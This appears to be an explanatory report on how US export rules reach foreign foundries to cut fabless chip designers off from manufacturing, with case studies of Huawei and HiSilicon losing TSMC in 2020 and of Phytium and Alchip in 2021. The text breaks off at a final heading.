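# Foundry access as an export control on chip designers without factories

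## Chip designers without factories and the export law that reaches their suppliers

Most companies that sell computer chips do not own factories. These fabless companies, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, design chips and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to manufacture them. In 2020 the United States began using this arrangement as an export control. It forbade foundries in other countries to make certain chips for certain customers, on the grounds that the foundries use American machines and software. The first target was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, followed by Russian processor designers and Chinese designers of artificial-intelligence (AI) chips.

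A chip designer without a factory can still design chips after an export rule cuts off its foundry, but that foundry can no longer make them. The harm to the designer depends on how easily it can find another foundry. Whether the US government can impose such a rule depends on how far American law applies to products that foreign companies make abroad.

### From design file to finished chip

Suppose a hypothetical fabless company in Shanghai designs an AI processor for TSMC to make in Taiwan. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, a 2023 paper by the Princeton engineers Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, sets out the steps. The company's engineers write a description of the chip's logic in code and simulate it. They then begin the tape-out, which converts that code into a physical drawing. One program translates the code into logic gates, and another arranges the gates and routes the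 metal wires between them, using a library of ready-made circuit shapes. Other programs compare the drawing with the intended circuit and check it against the foundry's design rules, which limit properties such as the width and spacing of wires. The company does all of this in Shanghai, mostly on software from American vendors, and sends TSMC the finished layout as a file.

In Taiwan, TSMC turns the file into photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Machines project each pattern onto a silicon wafer, etch it into the surface and deposit metal on top, one layer at a time. A batch of about 25 wafers takes 12 to 20 weeks. TSMC, or an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), then cuts each wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon inside the chips, tests them and seals the good ones in packages. Most OSAT plants are in Taiwan, mainland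 China and Southeast Asia. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the die in the same package and feeds it data. HBM comes mainly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. The finished chip then goes to Shanghai or directly to whoever is building the servers.

Nvidia works the same way on the largest scale. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, the three companies mentioned above supply its memory, and contractors including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package its final products. The company says it owns no factories so that it can avoid many of the costs and risks of running them and concentrate on design. Of its roughly 42,000 employees, 31,000 work in research and development.

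In April 2024 TSMC put its spending on three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. A new foundry takes three to four years to build before it can start production, according to Ning and colleagues, and the share of working dies on each wafer tends to rise the longer a process has been running. Such a plant is profitable only if it stays close to full for years. Few designers sell enough chips to fill one alone, but a foundry can fill it by combining orders from many designers.

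The same economics has thinned out the foundries. The industry sorts manufacturing technology into process nodes, generations named in nanometres (28 nm, 16 nm, 7 nm), where a smaller name means a denser chip. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives these shares of the foundry market for the second quarter of 2026, all nodes together:

| Foundry | Home | Share of revenue |
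|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 5.9% |
| SMIC | China | 5.4% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 3.2% |

Fewer foundries make chips at 7 nm and below than the table suggests, because UMC and GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing smaller nodes before reaching 7 nm. Ning and colleagues counted three companies that produced at scale below 10 nm. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) lists three with 2 nm processes: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. But the first 2 nm products from Samsung and Intel were their own processors, so they have little experience making 2 nm chips for other designers. SMIC can make 7 nm chips without the newest lithography machines. A designer that wants a current AI processor in volume has TSMC as its first realistic option and very few others.

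### Why a designer cannot simply switch

Ning and colleagues explain that designers have to choose the foundry and the node while they are still designing, because the cell libraries and ready-made circuit blocks that go into a layout are specific to both. A designer who changes foundries can keep the code that describes the chip's logic, but needs a new layout from a new library, new checks against different design rules, new masks, and new tests of the finished silicon.

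Tesla has run into this problem with its AI5 processor, which it is having two foundries build. Elon Musk said the two versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung and TSMC*). Even moving a design between processes at the same foundry takes work. Synopsys, an American vendor of design software, describes transferring an analog circuit from Samsung's 14 nm process to its 5 nm process by first mapping every type of device and parameter in the old design kit to its equivalent in the new one, and then re-optimizing the circuit across hundreds of combinations of operating conditions. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) point out in *The EDA Primer* that newer nodes make this harder because each brings more design rules and higher design costs.

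In a case study close to the situation of a designer that has lost its foundry, the Princeton team examines what Apple would have to do to make its A11 phone processor again, given that TSMC had reported no revenue from the 10 nm process used to make it. Apple would have to start over from tape-out at another node. The team's model gives an idea of the time involved through a different design, patterned on AMD's Zen 2 processors. A compute die with 475 million transistors that engineers must lay out and verify afresh needs 3.6 weeks of tape-out at 14 nm and 10.4 weeks at 7 nm. Fabrication adds between 12 weeks on old nodes and 20 weeks at 5 nm, and packaging adds six. At 7 nm, the total is between 28 and 36 weeks.

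This is closer to a minimum than a forecast because it assumes no queue at the new foundry, no mistakes that force a second attempt, and no changes to the logic. In the A11 case, the model also assumes a team of 100 tape-out engineers. The queue alone could matter a lot, since TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were fully booked in mid-2026. Ning and colleagues also warn that they cannot verify the absolute values, because foundries and designers keep the real ones secret.

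Their evidence on cost is less complete. Adding one accelerator block of about 46 million transistors to a 5 nm chip costs $6.8 million in tape-out alone. Rough scaling suggests that a die with ten times as many new transistors would cost tens of millions of dollars before the foundry delivered any chips for sale. Migration software like Synopsys's should lower both figures over time.

A solvent designer can change foundries in most of a year if another foundry will take the order. A rule aimed at one foundry would therefore be an expensive inconvenience, but a rule that binds every foundry using American tools is much worse because it also removes the alternatives at the same time.

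### What the foundry itself depends on

Nearly every advanced foundry has American tools. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell machines that deposit material on wafers, etch it away and inspect the result. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies supply coating, cleaning and etching equipment. The most advanced nodes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The leading vendors of chip design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are both American. Foundries depend on that software too, because their customers cannot produce a valid layout without programs tuned to the foundry's process.

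A foundry's machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the vendor's engineers, so a supplier can harm the foundry by withholding support long after the original sale. BIS's *Part 734* (2026), which defines the scope of the American export regulations, notes that Japan added immersion lithography and other advanced chipmaking equipment to its own control list for all regions in July 2023, and that the Netherlands did the same in September 2024.

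Machines made in other countries also contain American technology. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade bulletin, gives the example of a Korean machine developed with American technology. The Korean maker may be the only one who knows enough to identify that technology. A foundry manager who wanted to remove the American parts from a production line would have trouble finding them all, let alone replacing them.

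### How American export law follows goods abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses, along with related software and technology. BIS has authority only over items that are "subject to the EAR", with narrow exceptions for certain activities. Whether such an item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for. BIS stresses that being subject to the EAR and needing a license are separate questions, and this distinction explains much of what happened before 2020.

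The Commerce Control List sorts sensitive items into numbered categories and gives the reasons for controlling each. Control for "national security" brings strict license requirements, while control for "antiterrorism" alone generally requires no license for most countries, including China. BIS decides license applications under a stated review policy. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must show why BIS should make an exception, and under a policy of denial, an application has almost no chance.

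Many of the rules apply only to a seller with "knowledge" of the forbidden fact, but the regulations define knowledge so broadly that a foundry cannot protect itself by declining to ask who the customer is. The law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, and that investigators may infer it when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them.

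Anyone, in the United States or abroad, needs a license to send items subject to the EAR to an organization on the Entity List. Each entry states which items require a license, usually all of them, and which policy applies to reviewing applications. An ordinary entry does not make any additional items subject to the EAR.

Goods in the United States are subject to the EAR, and so are goods of US origin wherever they are. A product that a foreign company makes abroad comes in by two main routes. One is its American content, which the de minimis test measures:

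US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the finished product

For most destinations, including China, a product stays outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up 25% or less of its value. "Controlled" content is content that would itself need a license for the destination. The limit is 10% for a few heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and for some sensitive goods, including certain military items, any amount brings the product under the EAR. Suppose the Shanghai company's processor sells for $1,000 and contains $150 of controlled American components. The share is 15%, so the chip stays outside the EAR, but $300 of those components would bring it inside. The equipment and software in the $20 billion factory don't count toward the share, because a lithography machine or a layout program helps to make the chip but does not become part of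 it.

The other route is the direct product rule (in full, the foreign direct product rule), which covers foreign goods that owe their making to American technology even if they contain nothing American. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, a law-journal comment that is critical of the rule's later growth, traces it to 1959, when its purpose was to control military products manufactured overseas. Its logic has three parts: what the product is, what went into making it, and where it is going or who will use it. In the version that mattered for chips before 2020, which survives in today's regulations beside newer ones, a foreign-made item was subject to the EAR only if all of these held:

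- The item itself was on the Commerce Control List for national-security reasons.
- It was the immediate product of US-origin technology or software so sensitive that BIS normally required a written assurance from the foreign recipient, or it came out of a plant, or a major component of a plant, that was itself the product of such technology.
- Its destination was in one of the listed country groups, which include China and Russia.

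The condition on manufacture is easier to meet than it looks. A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine can be enough for everything a plant makes with it to meet the condition. Teter likens this to contamination and argues that the condition never limited the rule much. The rule stayed narrow for sixty years mainly because the product had to be something the government had already identified as dangerous in itself.

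### The example chip before 2020

Suppose that in 2019 BIS puts the Shanghai company on the Entity List with an ordinary entry, which requires a license for every item subject to the EAR. American law could apply to the company's processor at several points between design and delivery.

| Point in the chain | American link | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Design software, from a US vendor to Shanghai | US-origin software | The vendor needs a license for new copies and updates; copies already installed still run |
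| Layout file, from Shanghai to Taiwan | Product of US software | Usually none |
| Masks and wafers at TSMC | US machines, and foreign machines built with US technology | None: TSMC is not on the list, and the machines stay in its factory |
| Memory and other parts in the package | Possibly US-origin components | They count toward the 25% limit if they are controlled |
| Finished chip, from Taiwan to Shanghai | US tools made it; little or no US content is in it | None, unless the chip fails the de minimis test or meets all three conditions of the old direct product rule |

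The last row is decisive because the company cannot do without delivery of the chip. The processor is Taiwanese silicon in an Asian package, and its controlled US content is well under 25%. Under the direct product rule, the destination condition is met because China is in the relevant country group. The manufacturing condition may or may not be met, since many of the categories that cover chip software and technology carried no national-security control, as Cleary Trade Watch observes, though some did. The product condition ordinarily fails because commercial processors were generally on the control list for antiterrorism reasons only. The chip is therefore not subject to the EAR, and TSMC can ship it to a company on the Entity List without a US license. The law firm Winston & Strawn gives much the same account in *BIS Closes Loopholes for Huawei*, saying that such products had fallen outside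 BIS's jurisdiction by the time they reached Huawei.

An Entity List entry still seriously hurt a company that bought American chips, because every purchase now needed a license. It did much less harm to a company that designed its own chips. That company lost software updates and American components, which mattered over several years, but its foundry could keep making its chips.

The two obvious ways to close the gap were to lower the 25% limit or widen the direct product rule. American officials considered lowering the limit for Huawei, but according to Covington the idea stalled because it seemed unlikely to have much effect. This makes sense for foundry chips, because they depend on the United States for manufacturing tools, which a content test doesn't count however low the limit is. In May 2020, BIS widened the direct product rule instead.

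## Huawei and HiSilicon lose TSMC, 2019 to 2021

Huawei sells telecommunications networks and phones, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs many of the chips for them. HiSilicon owns no factory, and in 2019 TSMC was making its most advanced designs, including the Kirin processors in Huawei's best phones. On May 16, 2019, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List. It added 46 more affiliates that August. BIS cited an indictment in which federal prosecutors in New York accused Huawei of breaking American laws and of deceptive acts to escape detection.

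BIS reviewed license applications for sales to these companies under a presumption of denial. The law firm White & Case (2019) noted that no license exceptions, which let many routine exports go ahead without an application, were available for Huawei.

### Another year of lawful supply

Some suppliers restricted or suspended their business with Huawei at once. Google announced that it would restrict Huawei's access to the Android operating system and to apps such as Gmail and the Play store on new phones. Arm, the British company whose processor architecture HiSilicon uses, suspended its dealings with Huawei. After a preliminary review, TSMC concluded that its shipments complied with the rules and left its sales forecast unchanged, according to the Taiwanese government outlet OCAC News.

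A few days later, TSMC's spokesperson, Elizabeth Sun, told reporters the reason was that TSMC's products contained less than 25% US-origin software and technology "during the production process", citing an internal assessment and an outside American lawyer (Taipei Times, 2019). Her explanation mixed the de minimis test, which does not count production tools, with the direct product rule, but TSMC's conclusion was sound under both.

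Huawei's purchases from TSMC grew quickly in 2019, the year of the listing. *Huawei Contributed $5.1 Billion In Revenue To TSMC In 2019* (2020), from the technology site Gizchina, put the increase over 2018 at more than 80%, which raised Huawei's share of TSMC's revenue from 8% to 14%. TSMC does not name its large customers, but the risk section of its 2020 annual report is consistent with this, showing that its second-largest customer accounted for less than 10% of revenue in 2018 and 14% in 2019. The listing may have contributed to the growth, because Huawei could use chips that HiSilicon designed instead of buying American ones. Buying more from TSMC also left Huawei more exposed to anything that might happen to TSMC.

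### The rule of May 15, 2020

BIS issued the new rule on May 15, 2020. The rule took effect immediately, and BIS took public comments afterward. TSMC announced its plan for an advanced factory in Arizona the same day the rule was issued.

The rule added a footnote to the Entity List. BIS marked the entries for Huawei and 114 affiliates with the number 1, and a broader direct product rule applied to every company with that mark. Skadden (2020), a law firm, said the footnote brought two new categories of foreign-made items under the EAR. BIS kept a version of the old test's condition on American technology but replaced the conditions on the product and its destination with one based on the customer's identity (Federal Register, *Export Administration Regulations*, 2020). The rule could therefore cover an ordinary chip going to any country where one of the marked companies operated.

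BIS also loosened the technology condition by listing 16 categories of software and technology for electronics, computing and telecommunications. Half of them are low-sensitivity categories that the US government controls mainly for antiterrorism reasons, and they would never have triggered the old rule. They are broad enough to cover common chip-design software and the technology behind common factory machines.

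One of the two new categories covered items that Huawei produced or developed with the listed American software or technology. BIS gave the example of a chip design that a Huawei company creates with such software. That design became subject to the EAR even if Huawei's engineers did all the work in Shenzhen. On its own, this category would not have stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, because the license requirement applied to items going to Huawei, and a layout file goes from Huawei to the foundry.

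The category that stopped TSMC covered chips made to Huawei's designs. A chip needed a license when all of these were true:

- A plant outside the United States made it, and the plant, or a piece of equipment essential to production, was itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. It did not matter whether the machine came from an American or a foreign factory.
- The chip was a direct product of software or technology that a marked company had produced or developed. In practice, this meant that Huawei or HiSilicon had designed it.
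- The seller had "knowledge" that the chip was destined for a marked company.

The broadly defined knowledge condition would matter for a distributor several steps away from Huawei. TSMC could not claim ignorance, because HiSilicon itself had sent the design and placed the order.

A savings clause let foundries finish any chip they had started before May 15 and ship it without a license until September 14, 2020. Anything they started on or after May 15 needed a license immediately. The clause gave foundries about 17 weeks, roughly the time a batch of wafers spends in the factory. BIS matched the two deliberately, and later explained that it had worked with many producers to set the length.

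TSMC followed the timetable. On its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on July 16, executives said the company had taken no new orders and started no new production for Huawei since May 15, and did not plan to ship it wafers after September 14.

### Chips that other companies designed

The May rule depended on who had designed the chip, so Huawei could stop using HiSilicon's processors and buy similar ones from a foreign designer such as Taiwan's MediaTek. TSMC could make a MediaTek processor on the same machines that it had used for the Kirin, and MediaTek could sell it to Huawei without a license, because no marked company had designed it. American chip companies complained because their own products were subject to the EAR and needed a license, which gave a large customer a reason to buy from their foreign competitors instead.

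Companies that wanted to comply also had difficulty tracing who had designed a chip, because chips often combine blocks from several designers. One commenter asked how a manufacturer could investigate the design history of everything its customers and suppliers sold. Another proposed exempting chips that Huawei had not "wholly or primarily" developed, which would have made the test easier to apply but widened the gap.

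BIS solved both problems by deleting the design test. The new rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), took effect on August 17, 2020. It covered chips from any plant with essential equipment derived from listed American technology, "no matter from whose design", if the seller knew that either of two things was true:

- The chip would go into, or help to produce or develop, any part, component or equipment that a marked company produced, purchased or ordered.
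- A marked company was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user.

The new wording also covered indirect sales to Huawei. The May rule applied only if the chip itself was destined for Huawei. From August, a chipmaker needed a license to sell chips to an unlisted manufacturer of camera modules if the chipmaker knew that Huawei had ordered the modules. A note also classed unfinished wafers as products, so that a foundry could not avoid the rule by leaving the last steps to another company.

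An industry association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as analog and radio chips at 28, 65 and 130 nm, which it considered much less important for security. BIS refused, saying that the government had considered a technology threshold before the May rule and decided it needed to review all transactions. The Huawei rule therefore targets a customer, unlike the later American rules for AI chips that depend on how powerful a chip is.

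BIS distinguished between chips by capability only in its policy for deciding license applications. It would review applications case by case if the chips could support only telecommunications equipment and devices below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. All other applications still faced a presumption of denial.

The savings clause allowed much less time for the newly covered chips. A foundry could finish those it had started before August 17, but the deadline remained September 14. Sellers of off-the-shelf chips thus had four weeks, too little time to complete a wafer that has just entered the factory. One company asked for an extension to November 15, but BIS refused, saying that no other producer had requested one.

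### Two processors under the three rules

The table follows a Kirin processor, which HiSilicon designs, and an off-the-shelf phone processor from a Taiwanese designer. TSMC makes both in Taiwan, and both contain little American content.

| Transaction | From May 16, 2019 | From May 15, 2020 | From August 17, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC delivers a Kirin processor to HiSilicon | No license needed | License needed, presumption of denial; wafers started earlier may ship until September 14 | Same |
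| The Taiwanese designer sells its 5G processor to Huawei | No license needed | No license needed | License needed, presumption of denial |
| The Taiwanese designer sells Huawei a processor that supports only 4G | No license needed | No license needed | License needed, case-by-case review |
| The Taiwanese designer sells a chip to a module maker, knowing that Huawei has ordered the modules | No license needed | No license needed | License needed |

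The May 2020 rule covers the Kirin because HiSilicon designed it, TSMC makes it on a line that includes essential American machines, and TSMC knows who the customer is. The August rule therefore adds nothing for this chip. The Taiwanese processor comes off the same line, and its maker also knows that Huawei is buying it. The May rule leaves it out only because Huawei did not design it, and the August rule covers it by removing that design condition.

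The rules also applied to foundries inside China. SMIC used American equipment and was outside the United States, so it needed a license to make Huawei's chips, just as TSMC did. Huawei had begun placing some 14 nm orders with SMIC by July 2020, according to Liu's *TSMC Will Cut Off Supply to Huawei In September*. But SMIC could not replace TSMC at the time. Its technology was generations behind, as Fortune (2020) reported, and in 2019 its total revenue was about $3 billion, while TSMC sold $7 billion worth of chips in mainland China alone.

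### TSMC fills the gap

Huawei provided 14% of TSMC's revenue. In July 2020 *Huawei order cut may cost TSMC a 30% drop in sales* (2020), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who thought TSMC's sales could fall by 20% to 30% in the fourth quarter.

TSMC's revenue did not fall when it lost Huawei as a customer. Revenue in the fourth quarter of 2020 was NT$361.5 billion, up 1.4% from the third quarter and 14% from the same period in 2019 (TSMC, 2021). Huawei's absence is visible only in the regional breakdown. China's share of revenue fell from 22% in the last quarter of 2019 to 6% in the last quarter of 2020, according to Zhu (2021) of S&P Global, or from about NT$70 billion to about NT$22 billion. Revenue from everywhere else rose by more than a third, from about NT$247 billion to NT$340 billion.

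TSMC lost Huawei's business at a fortunate time, when demand for 5G phones and high-performance computing was growing and the pandemic had led customers to build up larger inventories than usual. Some of the new orders probably resulted from Huawei's troubles. On TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), an analyst described phone makers buying aggressively on the assumption that Huawei would be "dead next year". TSMC's July forecast of more than 20% growth for 2020 already accounted for the new rule, and by October the company had raised it to about 30%.

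The US government had reason to worry that TSMC would instead remove American technology from its factories. When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC could build an advanced production line without any American content in the next five or ten years, its executives said that this would be extremely difficult and that they were not working on it. The three biggest American equipment makers alone held more than 40% of the equipment market in 2019, according to Counterpoint Research. TSMC kept its American equipment and gave up Huawei as a customer, and it had little financial reason to regret the choice because it replaced the lost revenue within a quarter.

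### Huawei's stockpile

The savings clause gave Huawei four months to take delivery of chips that it would not be able to get again. TSMC's accounts suggest that it used them. In its 2020 annual report, TSMC lists an unnamed "Customer B" that bought NT$152.9 billion worth of goods and services in 2019 and NT$167.4 billion in 2020. The 14% share in 2019 identifies this customer as Huawei almost certainly. (TSMC reuses the label: TSMC's "Customer B" for 2021 accounted for 10% of revenue in a year when Huawei was receiving nothing.)

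Sales to Huawei thus rose by 9.5% even though they stopped after eight and a half months. Per month of supply, they rose by 55%, from about NT$12.7 billion to NT$19.7 billion. Huawei's phone sales were falling that year, so the increase is hard to explain without stockpiling, though it isn't proof. Some of it must reflect the higher price of 5 nm wafers, which TSMC began to sell that year, and TSMC attributes the change only to customer demand. TSMC started no wafers for Huawei after May 15, so the chips it delivered over the summer came from wafers started before the rule existed, and Huawei had evidently ordered heavily in advance.

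Huawei launched its Mate 40 phones in October 2020 with the Kirin 9000, a 5 nm processor made by TSMC. It was still using the processor in some P50 phones in July 2021, ten months after TSMC's last delivery.

### Phones, revenue and the sale of Honor

In early August 2020, before the deadline, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that its phones had "no chip supply", Barrett (2020) reported in Fortune. Huawei was then the largest phone maker in the world, and Yu said the company would ship slightly fewer than the 240 million phones it shipped in 2019. The fall was much larger than he forecast. The market research firm IDC counted 189 million Huawei phones for 2020, more than a fifth fewer than the year before.

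In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its brand of cheaper phones, to a group of Chinese dealers and distributors. Honor was shipping more than 70 million phones a year. Huawei said its phone business could no longer obtain the technology it needed and the sale would help Honor survive. Under its new owners Honor was not on the Entity List, and by mid-2021 it was selling phones with Qualcomm processors.

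The company's annual reports show how long it took for the damage to reach the accounts (in billions of yuan):

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 859 | 891 | 637 |
| Consumer business, mostly phones | 467 | 483 | 243 |
| Network equipment for telecom operators | 297 | 303 | 281 |

Huawei's revenue still grew in 2020, although the foundry rule had been in force for more than half the year. In 2021 its consumer revenue fell by half, partly because its accounts no longer included Honor's sales.

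HiSilicon's revenue isolates the effect of losing the foundry better than Huawei's does. The market research firm Gartner estimated that HiSilicon's revenue fell 81%, from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, and named the American sanctions as the direct cause. Some of the 2021 revenue would have come from chips already in stock.

BIS allowed some sales to continue. According to Caixin Global (2020), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined in October 2020 to comment on reports that TSMC had received a limited license. TSMC confirmed only that it would ship nothing to Huawei in the fourth quarter. Qualcomm said in November that it had obtained a license for a number of products, including some 4G chips. That license is why the other P50 phones of 2021 contained a 4G version of Qualcomm's best processor.

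Records that Congress released in October 2021 show that BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, worth about $61 billion in total. Actual sales were probably lower, because companies don't necessarily sell everything that a license permits. The licenses kept Huawei in the phone business, but in the shrinking 4G part of the market, where each chip was worth less to Huawei every month. TSMC estimated that 5G phones would make up a high-teens percentage of the market in 2020 and much more in 2021.

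### Separating the foundry from Google and American parts

Huawei lost Google's services and free access to American components in May 2019, sixteen months before it lost TSMC, so the foundry rule does not explain everything that happened to its phones. The dates and places of the losses help to separate the causes.

Google's withdrawal mattered abroad, where customers would notice the absence of the Play store. Chinese phone buyers had never had it. A temporary license softened the effect by allowing support for phones already on the market, until BIS let it expire in August 2020. Huawei's phone sales outside China were 35% lower in the first quarter of 2020 than a year before, according to Fortune (2020). The pandemic may explain some of this drop, but the foundry rule cannot, because BIS had not yet issued it. The pattern held for the whole of 2020, when Huawei's revenue rose by about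 15% in China and fell by about 12% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Losing unrestricted access to American components seems to have done less visible harm in the same period. Huawei shipped more phones in 2019 than in 2018, and its consumer revenue rose by about a third. It had stocks of parts, and it could replace many American chips with foreign ones or with HiSilicon's own designs, which TSMC was still making.

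Huawei's revenue in China declined only after September 2020, falling by roughly 30% in 2021. Of the candidate explanations, only the loss of chips and the resulting sale of Honor fit both the timing and the place. The loss of Google's services cannot explain the decline in China, and neither can the original Entity List entry, because Huawei's revenue there grew for a year and a half while the entry was in force.

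The figures do not separate the effect of losing TSMC from the effect of losing other suppliers. The August rule applied to every foreign chip made in a plant with the listed American technology, including memory chips, image sensors and radio components as well as processors. Even the P50 phones with a Kirin 9000 could not connect to 5G networks, although the processor had a 5G modem. Press reports at the time attributed this to a shortage of the radio parts that sit between the modem and the antenna. Even with unlimited Kirin processors, Huawei would have had trouble selling expensive phones in 2021 without these other parts. The May rule was in force alone for only three months. By itself, it might have done much less damage, because Huawei could have bought MediaTek's processors.

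### Whether the rule worked

The headline of Barrett's August 10, 2020, article included the early verdict "It's working." At the time, TSMC was still delivering chips, Huawei led the world phone market, and BIS had not yet closed the gap for chips that others had designed.

A fairer judgment depends on what BIS was trying to achieve, but BIS never named a measurable goal. In the August rule, BIS said it aimed to limit certain companies' access to American technology for designing and producing items abroad, because those companies pose a significant risk to national security. One commenter guessed that the aim was to keep Huawei from designing its own chips for the world's telecommunications networks. BIS answered the commenter's question about licenses but did not address the guess.

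The rule worked well for the narrow purpose of denying Huawei access to foundries. TSMC, previously Huawei's most important manufacturer, took no new orders from May 15 and made no deliveries after mid-September. In 2024 it still said it had supplied Huawei with nothing since then (Fortune, 2024), although by that time some of its chips had reached Huawei through another customer. No rival foundry replaced TSMC with comparable technology. The US government chose to grant the licenses for $61 billion as exceptions, and it could refuse such licenses later.

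The rule did much less damage to Huawei's network business, which was the reason American officials had been warning other countries about the company. Revenue from telecom operators barely changed in 2020 and fell by about 7% in 2021, compared with 50% for the consumer business. One possible reason is that operators buy equipment in far smaller numbers than consumers buy phones, so a stockpile of chips lasts longer. Another is that many of the chips in a base station can come from older nodes. Some governments were also excluding Huawei from their 5G networks during these years, so it is unclear whether the chip rule caused even the 7% fall. The foundry cut-off did the most damage to phones, which had little to do with the security concern. Someone who thinks the real aim was to weaken Huawei as a company would count this as a success, since phones had been more than half of its revenue.

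No rule about foundries could directly stop a company from designing chips. Huawei kept HiSilicon's engineers on through 2021, and its managers said they did not expect the unit to make a profit. HiSilicon still had designs and people when Huawei returned to the high-end phone market in 2023 with processors made by SMIC.

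## Phytium and Russia's processor designers, 2021 to 2024

Huawei lost access to TSMC because BIS wrote a rule for that purpose. Phytium, a Chinese designer of processors for supercomputers, servers and PCs, seems to have lost access in April 2021 without such a rule. Two Russian designers lost access in 2022 under a rule that covered all of Russia, and no Russian foundry could make anything close to the chips TSMC had made for them.

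### The listing of April 2021

Phytium is the chip unit of China Electronics Corp., a state-owned conglomerate. It delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, up from 200,000 in 2019, and about 80% of them went to government customers, according to Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021). The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (April 7, 2021) described how a supercomputer at a Chinese military site simulated the flight of hypersonic vehicles. Analysts told the newspaper that Phytium had designed the machine's chips with American software and a Taiwanese factory had made them with American equipment.

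The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List the next day. Its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), imposed a license requirement for all items subject to the EAR, allowed no license exceptions and set a presumption of denial. It did not attach footnote 1, which applied the broader direct product rule to Huawei.

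Phytium was therefore in the same position as the example company in Shanghai after an ordinary listing. American vendors needed a license to sell it design software, but TSMC could deliver ordinary commercial processors without one. Caixin reported that a person familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg the listing would not stop Phytium from buying from TSMC.

Two Republican members of Congress, Michael McCaul and Tom Cotton, saw the same gap. In a letter that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published as *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, they wrote that a listing would restrict Phytium's access to design software. They urged the Commerce Department to add footnote 1 as well, but BIS did not.

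### What Alchip and TSMC did

Phytium bought its chips through Alchip Technologies, a Taiwanese design-services company. Alchip turns a customer's design into a layout, orders the wafers from TSMC, and sells the customer the finished chips. Because Alchip had its own American software, Phytium was less affected by losing access to it. But Phytium also needed both Alchip and TSMC to be willing to keep supplying it.

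On April 13 Alchip said that it had stopped shipments to Phytium and put all planned production on hold, the Taipei Times reported. At the time, Alchip had a written assurance from Phytium that none of its products were for military purposes, and it was still asking American lawyers whether the chips were subject to US export rules.

The only direct evidence about TSMC is press reporting. *US-China tech war*, an article by Feng and Pan in the South China Morning Post, cites one unnamed person who said that TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium. TSMC told the newspaper only that it would follow the law and the export restrictions. It had already said that it knew of no TSMC products destined for military use, according to Taiwan News.

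Alchip's calls with investors support the report. On the call for the second quarter of 2021, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Alchip Technologies Ltd*, chief executive Johnny Shen said a US attorney had concluded in a memo that Phytium's products were "not subject to EAR". Even so, Alchip received almost no revenue from Phytium that quarter. Shen said the design work had never stopped and was still earning milestone payments, but the next step depended on whether a "major supplier" would agree to make prototypes. On the next call, also transcribed by Alpha Spread, his colleague Daniel Wang said Alchip was discussing Phytium with its supplier, "mainly TSMC", and was not in a position to talk directly to the US government.

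Manufacturing had largely stopped, and it had not visibly restarted months later, even after a lawyer had found that the export rules did not apply. By the third-quarter call, the companies had agreed not to disclose more about Phytium's products. Shen said only that things were moving in a positive direction, so it is unclear whether TSMC ever resumed manufacturing. In October 2022 BIS closed the legal gap by giving Phytium a footnote 4 designation, which applies another broad direct product rule.

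### Alchip's lost revenue

Phytium provided 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020, or about $93 million. Alchip warned in April 2021 that it could lose up to 25% of that year's revenue, and its shares fell 34% in four trading sessions, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Alchip cut its 2021 revenue target from $360–370 million to $300 million.

Alchip then beat its lowered target by a wide margin. Alchip Technologies (2022) reported revenue of $372 million for 2021, 55% more than in 2020 and slightly above the target it had before the listing. Another Chinese customer replaced Phytium as the largest, with more than 30% of revenue in the second quarter. Alchip was also short of engineers and was offered more projects than it could accept, so people who might have worked on Phytium's chips had plenty of other work. Losing Phytium therefore cost Alchip very little, as was the case for TSMC when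 it lost Huawei.

### Why stop lawful work?

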